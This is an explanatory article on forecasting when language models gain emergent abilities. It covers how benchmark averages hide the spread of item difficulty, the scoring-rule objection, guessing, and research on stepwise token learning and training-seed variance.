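# Forecasting emergent abilities of language models from the difficulty of individual benchmark questions

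## What is an emergent ability, and what does a benchmark average hide?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a large body of training text. Models with more parameters and more training text predict better, and researchers can forecast that improvement well. They have had much less success forecasting when a larger model will start to do a particular task that smaller models cannot do at all, such as adding four-digit numbers or answering law exam questions. Some researchers try to improve these forecasts by studying individual test questions rather than just the total score, because models learn to answer some questions far earlier than others.

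### Training compute, benchmarks and chance

The usual measure of a model's scale is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), and a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. OpenAI trained the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, its 2020 model, on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 2.34 × 10²² FLOP for that run, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists 2.31 × 10²². The rule omits some of the computation that relates distant words to each other, which is a small share of the total in most models. Compute varies by factors of thousands, so charts show it on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies it by the same factor.

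A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, called items. MMLU, one of the most widely used, has 14,042 multiple-choice items from 57 subjects, and each item has four options. Aggregate accuracy is the share of items a model answers correctly. A model that guesses blindly on MMLU will get about 25%, the chance level. If the model must write out the answer, such as the digits of a sum, the chance level is close to zero.

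### Abilities that appear with scale

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training compute increases, accuracy stays near chance, then climbs well above chance. The emergence threshold is the amount of compute at which the climb begins.

Their examples come from the models of 2020 to 2022. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. LaMDA, a Google model family, did the same at about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

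A flat curve can mislead researchers. GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which has a broadly similar design, later beat chance on the same test after training with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times the compute used for the largest GPT-3.

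The definition is imprecise because "near-random" has no sharp boundary. When Wei and colleagues hand-sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative benchmark, two of them therefore had to agree on each task they labelled emergent. The threshold also depends on the training recipe. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA models with more parameters and more compute did not. A threshold is therefore specific to both a task and a family of models, and a forecast for one family may not hold for another.

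### The objection from all-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jump often comes from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token matches. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. The expected number of wrong tokens, a measure that gives partial credit, is 10 × (1 − p).

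| Per-token accuracy | Exact match on ten tokens | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

A modest rise in per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the model's exact-match score from 0.11 to 0.60. Below 0.70, the score stays near zero. A 200-item test would most likely record a zero for the model in the top row, since the expected number of fully correct answers is 0.2. The three researchers admit that the independence assumption is false for real models, but the curve it gives resembles the published ones. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) obtains a similar S-shaped curve for a different criterion of success, which requires every correct token to be among the model's top few guesses.

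Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo scored GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition in two ways. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped sharply as models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test problems, and with the larger sample even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact string match or a multiple-choice grade of 1 or 0.

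This probably explains a good deal for long answers scored by exact matching. But Wei and colleagues had already tried partial-credit metrics on three generative BIG-Bench tasks and still saw the jump. The most direct counter-evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), in which Du, Zeng and colleagues trained their own models on a fixed body of text and tracked them through training. They plotted performance against pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. MMLU accuracy stayed near 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The probability that the models gave to the right option started rising at about the same loss.

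The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth over all the options, did too. It had also been improving before that point, but this need not mean that the models knew more. On a four-option item, a model that puts all its probability on one wrong option scores 2 (lower is better), while a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, though it doesn't know the answer either.

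The loss itself can also drop abruptly. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on ten algorithmic problems, such as binary addition. On six of them, the loss barely moved or fell slowly over a wide range of compute, then dropped fast. The choice between accuracy and a smoother score can't explain these drops, but models trained on a single algorithm are very different from models trained on general text.

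Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claimed that some reported cases of emergence were products of the analysis, not that emergence is impossible. The dispute continues, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces emergent abilities together with the objection to them. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability that jumps under one metric and climbs smoothly under another should count as emergent.

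Forecasting doesn't require settling that question. A sum with nine of its ten digits right is still wrong, and anyone who plans to rely on a model, or worries about what someone else could do with it, needs to know how often it gets the whole answer right. Wu and Lo (2024) make this point in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and convert their smoother scores back to accuracy at the end. A smooth metric may help predict accuracy, but it doesn't replace the accuracy forecast.

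### Why the probability of the correct choice is not enough

On multiple-choice items, the natural smooth metric is the probability of the correct choice. For example, on an item with four options, a small model might assign 0.10 to the correct option and 0.60 to one wrong option, while a larger model assigns them 0.30 and 0.40. The probability of the correct choice has tripled, but both models get the item wrong because the grader looks only at the option with the highest probability. Another modest improvement would change the item's score from 0 to 1. Accuracy on a benchmark full of such items can therefore stay at chance while the probability of the correct choices rises steadily.

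Wei and colleagues saw something like this in three BIG-Bench classification tasks. The log-probability of the right answers rose with scale while accuracy stayed near chance. But the log-probability of the wrong answers rose too, and accuracy improved only at the scale where the two log-probabilities began to diverge.

Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right depends on how it spreads probability over the wrong options, as well as how much it gives the right one. A model that gives the right option 0.40 answers correctly if it splits the other 0.60 evenly among three wrong options, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.60 on one of them. This example is from *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which traces the problem through the whole calculation of a multiple-choice score.

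The calculation starts from the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer among everything it could have written. Taking the exponential turns this into a probability. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options then gives the right option's share among them, and accuracy is 1 if that share is the largest. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly each of these quantities correlated with training compute, item by item, across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of the items with the log-probability, about 40% with the right option's share, and fewer still with accuracy.

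Shifts in probability among the wrong options need not cancel out over a large benchmark, because a shift changes the score only on items where a wrong option is close to overtaking the right one or has just done so. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each item. They leave open whether anyone can do this precisely enough to be useful, since the probability on the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude at a given probability for the right one.

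### The average and its items

Write pᵢ(C) for the item curve of item i, the probability that a model with training compute C answers it correctly. (If each model gives one fixed answer, read this as the share of models at about that compute that get the item right.) For a benchmark of n items, the expected aggregate accuracy is the mean of the item curves:

A(C) = [p₁(C) + p₂(C) + … + pₙ(C)] / n

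This is true by definition, and the slope of the average is likewise the mean of the items' slopes. The average is therefore flat whenever those slopes add up to zero. All the items may be flat, or half may rise from 0.25 to 0.40 while the other half fall from 0.25 to 0.10, keeping the average at 0.25. Wu and Lo report opposite trends of this sort between easy and hard questions. The average climbs steeply only if many items become solvable at similar levels of compute.

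The usual alternative ignores the items and fits one curve to the average. This aggregate fit is often a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

A(x) = c + (u − c) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, c the floor, u the ceiling, k the steepness and m the midpoint of the rise. With models on both sides of the midpoint, the data fix all four numbers reasonably well. With models from the flat stretch alone, they fix the floor and very little else.

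Curves that are indistinguishable at the scale of existing models can give very different forecasts for larger ones. Suppose two accuracy curves each have a floor of 0.25, a ceiling of 1 and a steepness of 4, and the largest model so far has 10²² FLOP. A curve with its midpoint at 10²⁴ FLOP gives that model an accuracy of 25.03%, and one with its midpoint at 10²⁶ gives 25.00%. On a benchmark as large as MMLU, the sampling error at chance is about 0.4 percentage points, more than ten times the gap between the curves, so no measurement at this scale could distinguish them. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the first curve gives 62.5% and the second still gives 25%.

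Wu and Lo observe that published sigmoid fits usually include models past the emergence threshold. Such a fit extends a rise that has already started. To forecast the start of the rise, a method needs a quantity that changes while the benchmark average is still flat. The obvious candidates are the item curves or the probabilities behind them. If those are also flat, splitting the benchmark into individual questions doesn't improve the forecast.

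### Three kinds of forecast

People want different things from a forecast of benchmark results, and a method can be good at one of them and useless for another.

A forecast of a larger model's score is a number, such as 70% on MMLU, and its error is measured in percentage points. Schaeffer and colleagues mention two groups with a use for such forecasts: engineers deciding whether an expensive training run is worthwhile, and governments concerned with regulation and economic effects. Where accuracy is already climbing, even a simple curve may give a close forecast. Below the threshold where an ability emerges, a forecast of "no change" will be right for successive models, then badly wrong when a model crosses the threshold.

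Ranking training recipes is easier than forecasting their scores, because only the order has to be right. Suppose a developer trains small models on two mixtures of data to find out which mixture will do better at full size. A method that forecasts both scores ten points too low still picks the right one. If the small models all score at chance, their accuracy can't be used to rank the recipes, but the probability they give the correct choice may be useful, even if nobody can convert it into a score. The order can change as models get larger, if the recipe that starts behind improves fast enough to overtake the other.

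Predicting the emergence threshold means naming a place on the compute axis, and the natural measure of error is a factor of compute. This is hard even for a perfectly smooth curve. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) gives the formula for a loss that falls as a power law, L(x) = L∞ + B·x^(−α), where x is scale, L∞ the floor that the loss approaches, B a coefficient and α the exponent. The loss reaches a chosen level ε at

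x = (B / (ε − L∞))^(1/α)

If the fraction in brackets is 10 and the exponent is 0.10, the crossing comes at x = 10¹⁰. With an exponent of 0.09, it comes at an x about thirteen times larger. So an error that would barely affect a forecast of the next model's loss can put the threshold off by more than a factor of ten. The answer also depends on how the threshold is defined. Wu and Lo mark it by eye, at the compute where the accuracy on their charts turns sharply upward.

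## How does the spread of question difficulty shape the average curve?

A small mathematical model shows how the spread of question difficulties determines the steepness of a benchmark's average curve, and how much a researcher can learn about the questions from that curve alone. The derivation uses illustrative numbers, not data from a real benchmark.

### From item curves to the average

Let x again be the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so that one unit is a tenfold increase. Suppose a model answers an item correctly with probability

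p(x) = Φ((x − z) / s)

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The item's difficulty z is the value of x at which models solve it half the time. Its width s sets how gradually the curve rises, and when s is near zero, the curve jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 around z. For now, we assume that models can't get an item right by guessing.

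Suppose also that all items have the same width and that their difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An equivalent way to write the item curve is that the model succeeds whenever x is at least z + sε, where ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. Picking an item at random makes z random too. The quantity z + sε is then the sum of two independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean μ and variance s² + σ². Average accuracy is the probability that this sum is no larger than x:

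A(x) = Φ((x − μ) / √(s² + σ²))

The average has the same shape as an item curve, but its width combines the gradualness of each item with the spread of difficulties.

If accuracy on every item jumps from 0 to 1 at that item's difficulty (s = 0), average accuracy at x is the share of items with a difficulty below x. The table compares two benchmarks of this kind.

| Log10 compute relative to the mean difficulty | Accuracy if σ = 0.3 | Accuracy if σ = 1.5 |
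|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.0000 | 0.09 |
| −1 | 0.0004 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +0.5 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| +1 | 0.9996 | 0.75 |

With σ = 0.3, the benchmark looks like a case of emergence. A model one unit below the mean will most likely solve none of 1,000 items, and a tenfold increase in compute takes accuracy from about 5% to 95%. With σ = 1.5, the same climb takes an increase of about 86,000-fold and looks like steady progress, even though models go from failing to solving each individual item just as suddenly.

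Psychologists ran into this problem decades ago, when they averaged the learning curves of different people or animals. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who each jumped from chance to near-perfect accuracy in a single step, with the timing of the jumps drawn from a normal distribution. The group average still rose gradually. Smith and Ell cite an early warning by the psychologist Estes that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning research in neuroscience, traces similar complaints about group averages back to the 1930s.

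### Sudden and gradual items can give the same average

The average depends on s and σ only through s² + σ², so swapping their values leaves it unchanged. Suppose one benchmark has sharp items and widely spread difficulties (s = 0.14, σ = 0.48), and another has gradual items and tightly bunched difficulties (s = 0.48, σ = 0.14). Both averages have a width of 0.5 and agree at every level of compute. Testing more models or adding more items of the same sort can't distinguish the two benchmarks from their averages. The average does show that neither s nor σ can exceed 0.5.

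On the benchmark with sharp items, a model's pass rate on a typical item, meaning the share of its answers that are correct, goes from 5% to 95% when compute roughly triples. On the benchmark with gradual items, the same rise takes a 38-fold increase in compute. A researcher could see the difference by asking one model each question many times. At the midpoint, where both benchmarks average 50%, about 71% of the sharp items would have pass rates below 10% or above 90%, compared with almost none of the gradual items. Asking the model each question only once would not reveal this difference, because about half the answers would be correct on either benchmark.

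*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a common scale of capability to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each benchmark a slope, which it interprets as controlling the spread in difficulty of the benchmark's tasks. That interpretation is correct if success on each task rises over a range of capability that is narrow compared with the spread, but benchmark scores alone can't confirm this. The capability estimates don't depend on the interpretation.

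*EdgeBench* (2026), a study by ByteDance's Seed team, makes the same argument with time instead of compute on the horizontal axis. The team let AI agents work on 134 long tasks for at least 12 hours each and plotted the average score against the logarithm of elapsed time. A cumulative normal curve fit the averages with an error of 0.398 points on a 100-point scale, and a logistic curve, which is also S-shaped, fit with an error of 0.390. The paper's appendix describes the normal curve as a sweep across tasks of different difficulty, which is the s = 0 case.

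ByteDance's team prefers another explanation, that tasks have similar midpoints and progress at similar speeds, so the slope of the average reflects the speed on a typical task. They concede that the fit can't distinguish between the two explanations. As support for theirs, they report that an agent working continuously for 12 hours scored 43.0 on 17 tasks, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts scored 36.1. This is good evidence that agents build on their earlier work. But agents could also do that on tasks with widely spread midpoints, so the result doesn't show how spread out the midpoints are.

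The same appendix works out how much a spread between tasks flattens the average. Suppose the score y on each task grows at the rate βy(1 − y), where β is the speed that all tasks share. The average then grows at the rate

β × [ȳ(1 − ȳ) − V]

where ȳ is the average score and V is the variance of the scores across tasks. Two tasks that both stand at 0.5 give a growth rate of 0.25β. If one stands at 0.1 and the other at 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but it grows at only 0.09β. A researcher who took the slope of that average for the speed of a single task would put the speed far too low.

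Averages over repeated training runs are similarly ambiguous. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied small synthetic tasks on which some runs succeed and others fail at the same model size. The mean over runs can improve because more runs succeed or because the successful runs get better. On one task, mean accuracy fell over a range of model sizes even though the average for successful runs did not.

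Distinguishing sudden items from gradual ones therefore requires data on each item. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) estimates a boundary position and a width for every item, which correspond to z and s here. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) write accuracy as the mean of logistic item curves, each with its own difficulty and steepness.

Psychologists have a simpler method, the backward learning curve. They align each learner's results at the moment of success, then average across learners. When Smith and Ell did this with their simulated learners, the sudden jump reappeared. In data from real people learning to sort images by a rule, accuracy rose by about 0.40 between one block of six trials and the next. The method can exaggerate a jump because it defines success by a high score, which excludes high scores just before that point and low ones just after.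 Smith and Ell checked this with further simulations and found almost no distortion at the accuracies people showed. Benchmark researchers could align each item at its own threshold, but with one right-or-wrong answer per model the distortion would be severe, because every item would seem to jump from 0 to 1.

### When easy items give early warning

If the difficulties form a single bell curve, a forecaster can use scores on the easiest questions to predict when models will answer the rest. Suppose the average curve has a width of 0.5 and a midpoint at x = 24, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Models at x = 22.75 and x = 23 then score 0.6% and 2.3%. Applying the inverse of Φ turns these scores into −2.5 and −2.0, and the straight line through those two points reaches zero at x = 24. The forecaster has therefore found the midpoint using models with at most a tenth of that compute.

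Real data would be noisier. On a 1,000-item benchmark, those scores correspond to about 6 and 23 correct answers. If chance in the selection of test items changes the counts to 4 and 27, the forecast midpoint moves to about 23.7. With counts of 8 and 19, it moves to about 24.6. These two forecasts differ by almost a factor of eight in compute.

The assumed shape of the curve also matters most in the lower tail. A logistic curve can stay within about 0.01 of a normal one everywhere, which is why the two fit the *EdgeBench* averages almost equally well. But where the normal curve gives 0.0004, the matching logistic gives 0.0034, eight times as much. Early warning comes from this tail, but researchers usually choose the shape by how well it fits the middle of the curve.

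The forecast fails when question difficulties form two separate clusters. Suppose 5% of the questions have difficulties centred on x = 22 and the other 95% on x = 25, both with a spread of 0.3, and each question switches instantly from wrong to right. Models at x = 21.5 and 22 then score 0.24% and 2.5%. From these scores, the straight-line method predicts 50% accuracy at x = 23.1, but accuracy doesn't reach 50% until almost 25, which takes about 70 times more compute. The score stays at 5% from roughly x = 22.8 to 24. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) notes that averaging over different skills can create plateaus like this one, and *EdgeBench* lists a delayed take-off among the likely results when a task has separate modules.

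Looking at individual items helps with clumps only if models occasionally answer the hard items correctly before they can solve them reliably. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) samples answers until a correct one appears, up to about 100,000 times per question, which can detect pass rates of around 1 in 100,000. Under the normal item curve, an item reaches that rate 4.3 widths below its difficulty. For the sharp items with s = 0.14, the first correct answers would appear at a quarter of the compute needed to solve the item half the time. For the gradual items with s = 0.48, they would appear at less than a hundredth of it. Two benchmarks with identical averages can therefore give very different amounts of warning, although the exact factors depend on the lower tail of the item curve, which nobody has checked that far out.

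Some items may have no tail, because they need a skill that no small model has. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that ask a model to pick up deliberately unnatural patterns from a few examples. On three of them, one or both of the two smallest models produced no correct answers within the sampling limit. The true rate may not have been zero, but a forecaster has nothing to extrapolate from. On the other five, success rose faster with model size than the researchers' scaling formula allows. They suggest that a second, stronger mechanism inside the model may take over as it grows, though they call their test of this idea superficial. If they are right, a curve fitted to the early stage would miss the change.

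Being able to predict the average perfectly may help little in predicting when a particular ability will appear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a model of learning in which a network acquires separate skills, the most frequently used first. The loss is the combined frequency of the skills it still lacks. If there are many rare skills and few common ones, the loss falls smoothly while each rare skill appears suddenly. To forecast a given skill, one needs to know its place in the learning order as well as how the loss will fall.

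### Guessing buries the signal

Let g be the chance level of a multiple-choice benchmark. If a model guesses on every item it can't solve, the average becomes

A(x) = g + (1 − g) × Φ((x − μ) / √(s² + σ²))

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, use the same correction in their forecasts.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and its average curve has a width of 0.5. Without guessing, a model one unit of log compute below the midpoint answers about 23 items correctly, while a model that can't solve any items scores zero. With four options per item, the first model solves the same 23 and guesses about 244 of the rest correctly, for a total of 267. Pure guessing gives 250 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the extra 17 could easily be luck. The benchmark would need about 2,600 items for the gap to be twice the standard deviation,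 or about 35,000 for a model 1.25 units below the midpoint.

For this reason, Hu and colleagues restrict their method to tasks with a chance level of zero. Repeated sampling can separate a known answer from a guess if the guesses vary between samples. It helps little when a model picks the same option every time, because a lucky preference and real knowledge then give the same pass rate.

Assuming a fixed chance level is also too simple. When Wu and Lo grouped questions by difficulty, small models' accuracy on the hardest groups dropped to nearly zero, well below guessing. They attribute this to distracting questions. In the 1,000-item example, about 70 items with near-zero accuracy would cancel the 17 extra correct answers and return the average to 25%.

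## Do models learn single questions suddenly or gradually?

A benchmark average can look the same whether a model learns single questions suddenly or gradually, so researchers have to follow individual predictions as the model improves. Most of the detailed data are on next-token prediction rather than benchmark questions. A model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A probability of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.3, and 0.50 gives a loss of 0.7.

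"Suddenly" can mean three things, depending on what varies.

| What varies | What stays the same | What a sudden change looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | The model and the run | Loss stays flat for most of the run, then drops within a short stretch |
| Model size | The training recipe | One model fails and a slightly larger one succeeds |
| Random seed | Model size and recipe | Some runs succeed, others fail, and few land in between |

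The random seed determines a model's starting parameters and often the order of its training data. A change can be sudden with respect to one variable, such as training time, and gradual with respect to another, such as model size. Suppose every successful run picks up a skill within a few hundred steps, while the share of runs that succeed climbs slowly from 10% to 90% as models get larger. The skill then appears suddenly within a run, and runs of the same size with different seeds split into those that learn it and those that don't, but the average over many runs improves gradually with size.

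### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory in which sudden learning of small skills adds up to a smooth loss curve. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a rule, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the share of tokens that call for the k-th quantum follows a power law:

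pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

With α = 0.4, text calls for the 100th quantum about 630 times less often than for the first.

Suppose each token depends on one quantum, and its loss is b before the model learns that quantum and a afterwards. A model with the first n quanta has an average loss of

L(n) = a + (b − a) × [pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …]

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens that depend on quanta the model still lacks. Replacing the sum with an integral shows that it shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−α). The average loss therefore falls as a power law, although the loss on each token falls in a single step.

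Michaud and colleagues connect this to scale by assuming that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. The loss above the floor a then falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters. If a model needs a fixed number of examples of a quantum to learn it, rarer quanta require more text, and the loss falls more slowly with data, as D^(−α/(α+1)) for D training tokens.

On this theory, an ability appears suddenly if it depends on one quantum, or on several that are close together in the learning order, and improves gradually if its quanta are spread out. A forecaster could in principle predict when an ability will appear by estimating how often the skill behind it helps to predict the training text.

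Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the model must determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string is odd or even. They made some subtasks much more common than others, following the power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly.

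The theory predicted the timing less accurately. In theory, a subtask that is 100 times rarer should need 100 times as many training steps, but the measured relationship gives about 42 times as many. A forecaster who relied on the theory would expect the rare skill to take more than twice as many steps as it did, even though the experiment was designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

The results on real text were even less tidy. Michaud and colleagues measured losses on about 10 million tokens for models from Pythia, an openly available family, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). The loss dropped at one model size on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on many.

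This makes the theory hard to refute, because any gradual curve could be the sum of many small steps. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also note that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run at each size.

They looked for the quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how the model's parameters would have to change to improve each prediction. If each group corresponds to a quantum, the group sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08, but the measured exponent was −1.24. On the artificial problem, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1, so it is too inaccurate to be a strong test.

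The shape of the loss curve can't confirm the theory either. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law without assuming that skill frequencies follow one. It describes learning as crossing barriers whose heights follow an exponential distribution. If the time needed to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, those times follow a power law.

### A million tokens during training

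Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for sudden learning in much larger training runs on real text. The team, from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and two universities, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They saved copies of the model during training and measured each copy's loss on the same set of tokens. They released their analysis code and the loss trajectories of one million tokens.

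They fitted a sigmoid to each trajectory:

ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_end + Δ × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(t − τ)))]

Here t is the training step, ℓ_end the final loss, Δ the size of the drop, λ its steepness and τ its midpoint, which the researchers called the learning time. The middle 80% of the drop takes about 4.4/λ steps. The researchers also allowed Δ to be negative, because the loss on some tokens rises as the model forgets.

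On this description, each token lowers the average loss mainly around its own learning time, so the average falls faster when more tokens are near their learning times. Wang and colleagues found that the model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, roughly following a power law. When they gave every token's drop the same average shape, so that tokens differed only in their learning times, they could still reproduce how fast the average loss fell.

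The model learned tokens in books, papers and general web text early, and tokens in code latest on average. It learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a few preceding words before those that needed a long context. This order is broadly what the quantization model predicts.

The team then changed the mix of difficulties to see whether the average curve would change too. They trained a small model on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths. When all lengths were equally common, the model learned short expressions first, and the average loss fell almost in a straight line rather than as a power law.

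Two further experiments varied either the amount of training data or the size of the model. In the first, the team trained a 290-million-parameter model 50 times on between 1 and 35 billion tokens. In the second, they trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. The same kind of decomposition worked in both. But each point on the resulting curves comes from a separate run with separately tuned settings, so a jump on a single token could reflect a difference between runs.

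Wang and colleagues also used learning times to choose training text. When they gave a model more text containing tokens it was about to learn, its validation loss fell 11% faster. Learning times therefore help identify what a model is ready to learn. But the result doesn't show whether learning is sudden, because it would be just as plausible if the model's predictions of each token improved slowly around its learning time.

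### Does a fitted sigmoid show a sudden change?

A good sigmoid fit doesn't show that a change was sudden. Depending on λ, a sigmoid can be nearly a vertical step or nearly a straight line. If the data cover only the middle quarter of the stretch where 80% of the drop happens, the curve stays within about 1% of a straight line. To show a sudden change, researchers need to compare the width of the drop with the length of the run and check whether a more gradual curve would fit just as well.

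Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid as a simple description and don't claim that learning follows it exactly. They report no token-by-token comparison with other shapes, such as a power law or a curve with two drops. A single sigmoid can't represent two drops, so if the loss on a token falls in two equal steps, the fit will either merge them into one wide drop or miss one. So their results don't contradict Michaud and colleagues' finding that most tokens improve at several model sizes.

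The match with the average loss doesn't settle the question either, because wide drops can add up to the same curve as narrow ones. The researchers also compared the average drop in seven types of text and found almost identical shapes. But each average covers many tokens, so all seven types could contain a similar mix of narrow and wide drops.

The raw trajectories are better evidence. Wang and colleagues plot 50 of them, five from each tenth of the range of learning times. The drops are visibly concentrated, and they come at very different points in training. For a few example tokens, the drop came at a similar time in three runs with different seeds, so it is unlikely to be noise. But Wang and colleagues picked the 50 tokens for their strong signal, which favours clear drops. The plots therefore show that sudden drops occur in real training, but they can't be used to estimate what share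 of tokens have them.

Many of the drops are also modest, with a median Δ of 0.815. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a drop of that size multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.3, for example from 0.20 to 0.45. That is a clear improvement, but the model still gives other tokens a combined probability of 0.55.

How sudden a drop looks also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. The sigmoids use training steps, while forecasts usually use the logarithm of compute. A 1,000-step drop centred on step 2,000 runs from step 1,500 to step 2,500, a 67% increase in training steps, while one centred on step 100,000 spans an increase of only 1%. If drops take similar numbers of steps throughout training, as Wang and colleagues' results suggest, the late ones will look almost instantaneous on a logarithmic axis.

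*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a sudden transition without using a logarithmic scale. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare, character by character, and saw an abrupt change in the words it produced but not in the loss curve. A result from one tiny model, visible only in some measures, is weak evidence about how larger models learn.

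Researchers could use the released trajectories for a stricter test by fitting a curve with one drop, a curve with two drops and a gradual curve to the losses of some saved copies of the model, then checking which curve best predicts the losses of the rest.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

A jump in score between two model sizes can also be partly due to luck. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports an experiment with 200 small models of each size, trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. The most common score jumped as models got larger, while the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy generally rose gradually.

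Training only one model per size can give misleading results even when the chance of success rises steadily with size. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and a researcher trains one model of each size. There is a 57% chance that the results show a single jump, with one or more smaller models all failing and the remaining larger models all succeeding. The size at which this jump appears would vary from one researcher to the next. There is a 41% chance that some larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded.

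The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous score, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain them. There was also a threshold in model size. Among models of a fixed width, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, and did so abruptly. This was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a forecaster who trains models from many random seeds could anticipate an ability at sizes where a typical run still fails.

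Results can even be more all-or-nothing in larger models. In another experiment, the researchers trained 80 three-layer models and 80 six-layer models to turn statements into questions. The three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on sentences designed to reveal which rule they had learned. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied a wrong rule.

Training many large language models from scratch would cost too much, so the team used a shortcut for MMLU. They took the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, and randomised its last attention layer and output layer. They then trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, every copy scored around chance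 or higher.

A score near 0% is far below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The copies in the low group had not learned to give a valid answer, so the split mostly reflects whether a copy learned the answer format, rather than its knowledge of particular questions. A model that learns the format can improve on thousands of questions at once, even if they vary widely in difficulty. A forecast based on individual questions would miss that jump if it treated every wrong answer as a lack of knowledge.

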